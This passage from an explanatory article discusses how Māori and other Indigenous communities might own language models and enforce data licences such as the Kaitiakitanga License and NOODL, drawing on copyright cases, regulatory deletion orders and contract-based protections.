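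Keegan wants to go beyond voices and build a separate language model for each iwi, such as Maniapoto or Tūhoe, that the iwi would own. Each iwi could then decide whether to release its model and settle most questions about how to tune it. But each model would probably have to start from a pretrained model made elsewhere. Recordings sufficient to build a voice are far too few to replace the values it learned in pretraining, although the iwi, as owner, could keep correcting the model.

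These proposals also differ because communities want different things. Sunaŵi, an online guide that Coleman and others started after a workshop in June 2026, warns that no single answer suits every Indigenous community and says that these communities "don't want technology; they want their languages to thrive".

### What happens if a developer ignores the licence

A company that wants to respect the Kaitiakitanga License can ask Te Hiku what it allows. If a company ignored the licence, Te Hiku might sue, but it would have a hard case. No court appears to have ruled on the licence. A US appeals court held in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, so unusual conditions would not by themselves defeat the claim. But the two sides could disagree about what counts as "the benefit of Māori". A company selling a te reo tutor could say that its product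 benefits Māori learners, and some Māori would agree.

Te Hiku would first have to show that the company had used its data, which is hard when the company keeps its sources private, as with Whisper. A community could add a few invented words to its online dictionary, as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets, and see whether a model repeats them. But learners of a revived language might start using the invented words too.

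The people with the strongest moral claim may also have no right to sue. In the Meta case that Pine describes, the terms of use belonged to the religious publisher, not to the speakers. For a 1986 thesis, a doctoral student studied the speech of Coleman's great-grandmother, who was fluent in Owens Valley Paiute. The thesis is now behind an academic paywall, so her own family can hardly access it, let alone license it.

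Even a successful lawsuit might not change the model. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, but the settlement did not require it to delete any model. It also covered only books on the US copyright register, which includes few recordings of elders. Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos, because it had misled those users. A similar order could remove a model from a company's servers, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

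New licences may be fairer but not much easier to enforce. Open Future's *NOODL An innovation in open data licensing* (2026) points out that ordinary open licences offer a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same terms, although the company can profit far more. NOODL, an African licence, therefore sets different conditions for different users and requires some of them to share benefits. A company that scrapes the data without reading the licence can ignore these conditions as easily as any others.

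Communities are better protected if they agree on terms before handing anything over. A contract like the ones FLAIR's lawyers are drafting could cover ratings, instructions and release as well as data, and require the developer to let the community inspect its records. Because the developer would have signed it, the community could enforce it without proving a breach of copyright. Keeping the only copy is safer still, which is one reason Amber Craig, in the workshop that Hill covered, wants data to remain in Māori hands. Neither precaution protects the old Bibles and word lists, which anyone can already copy.
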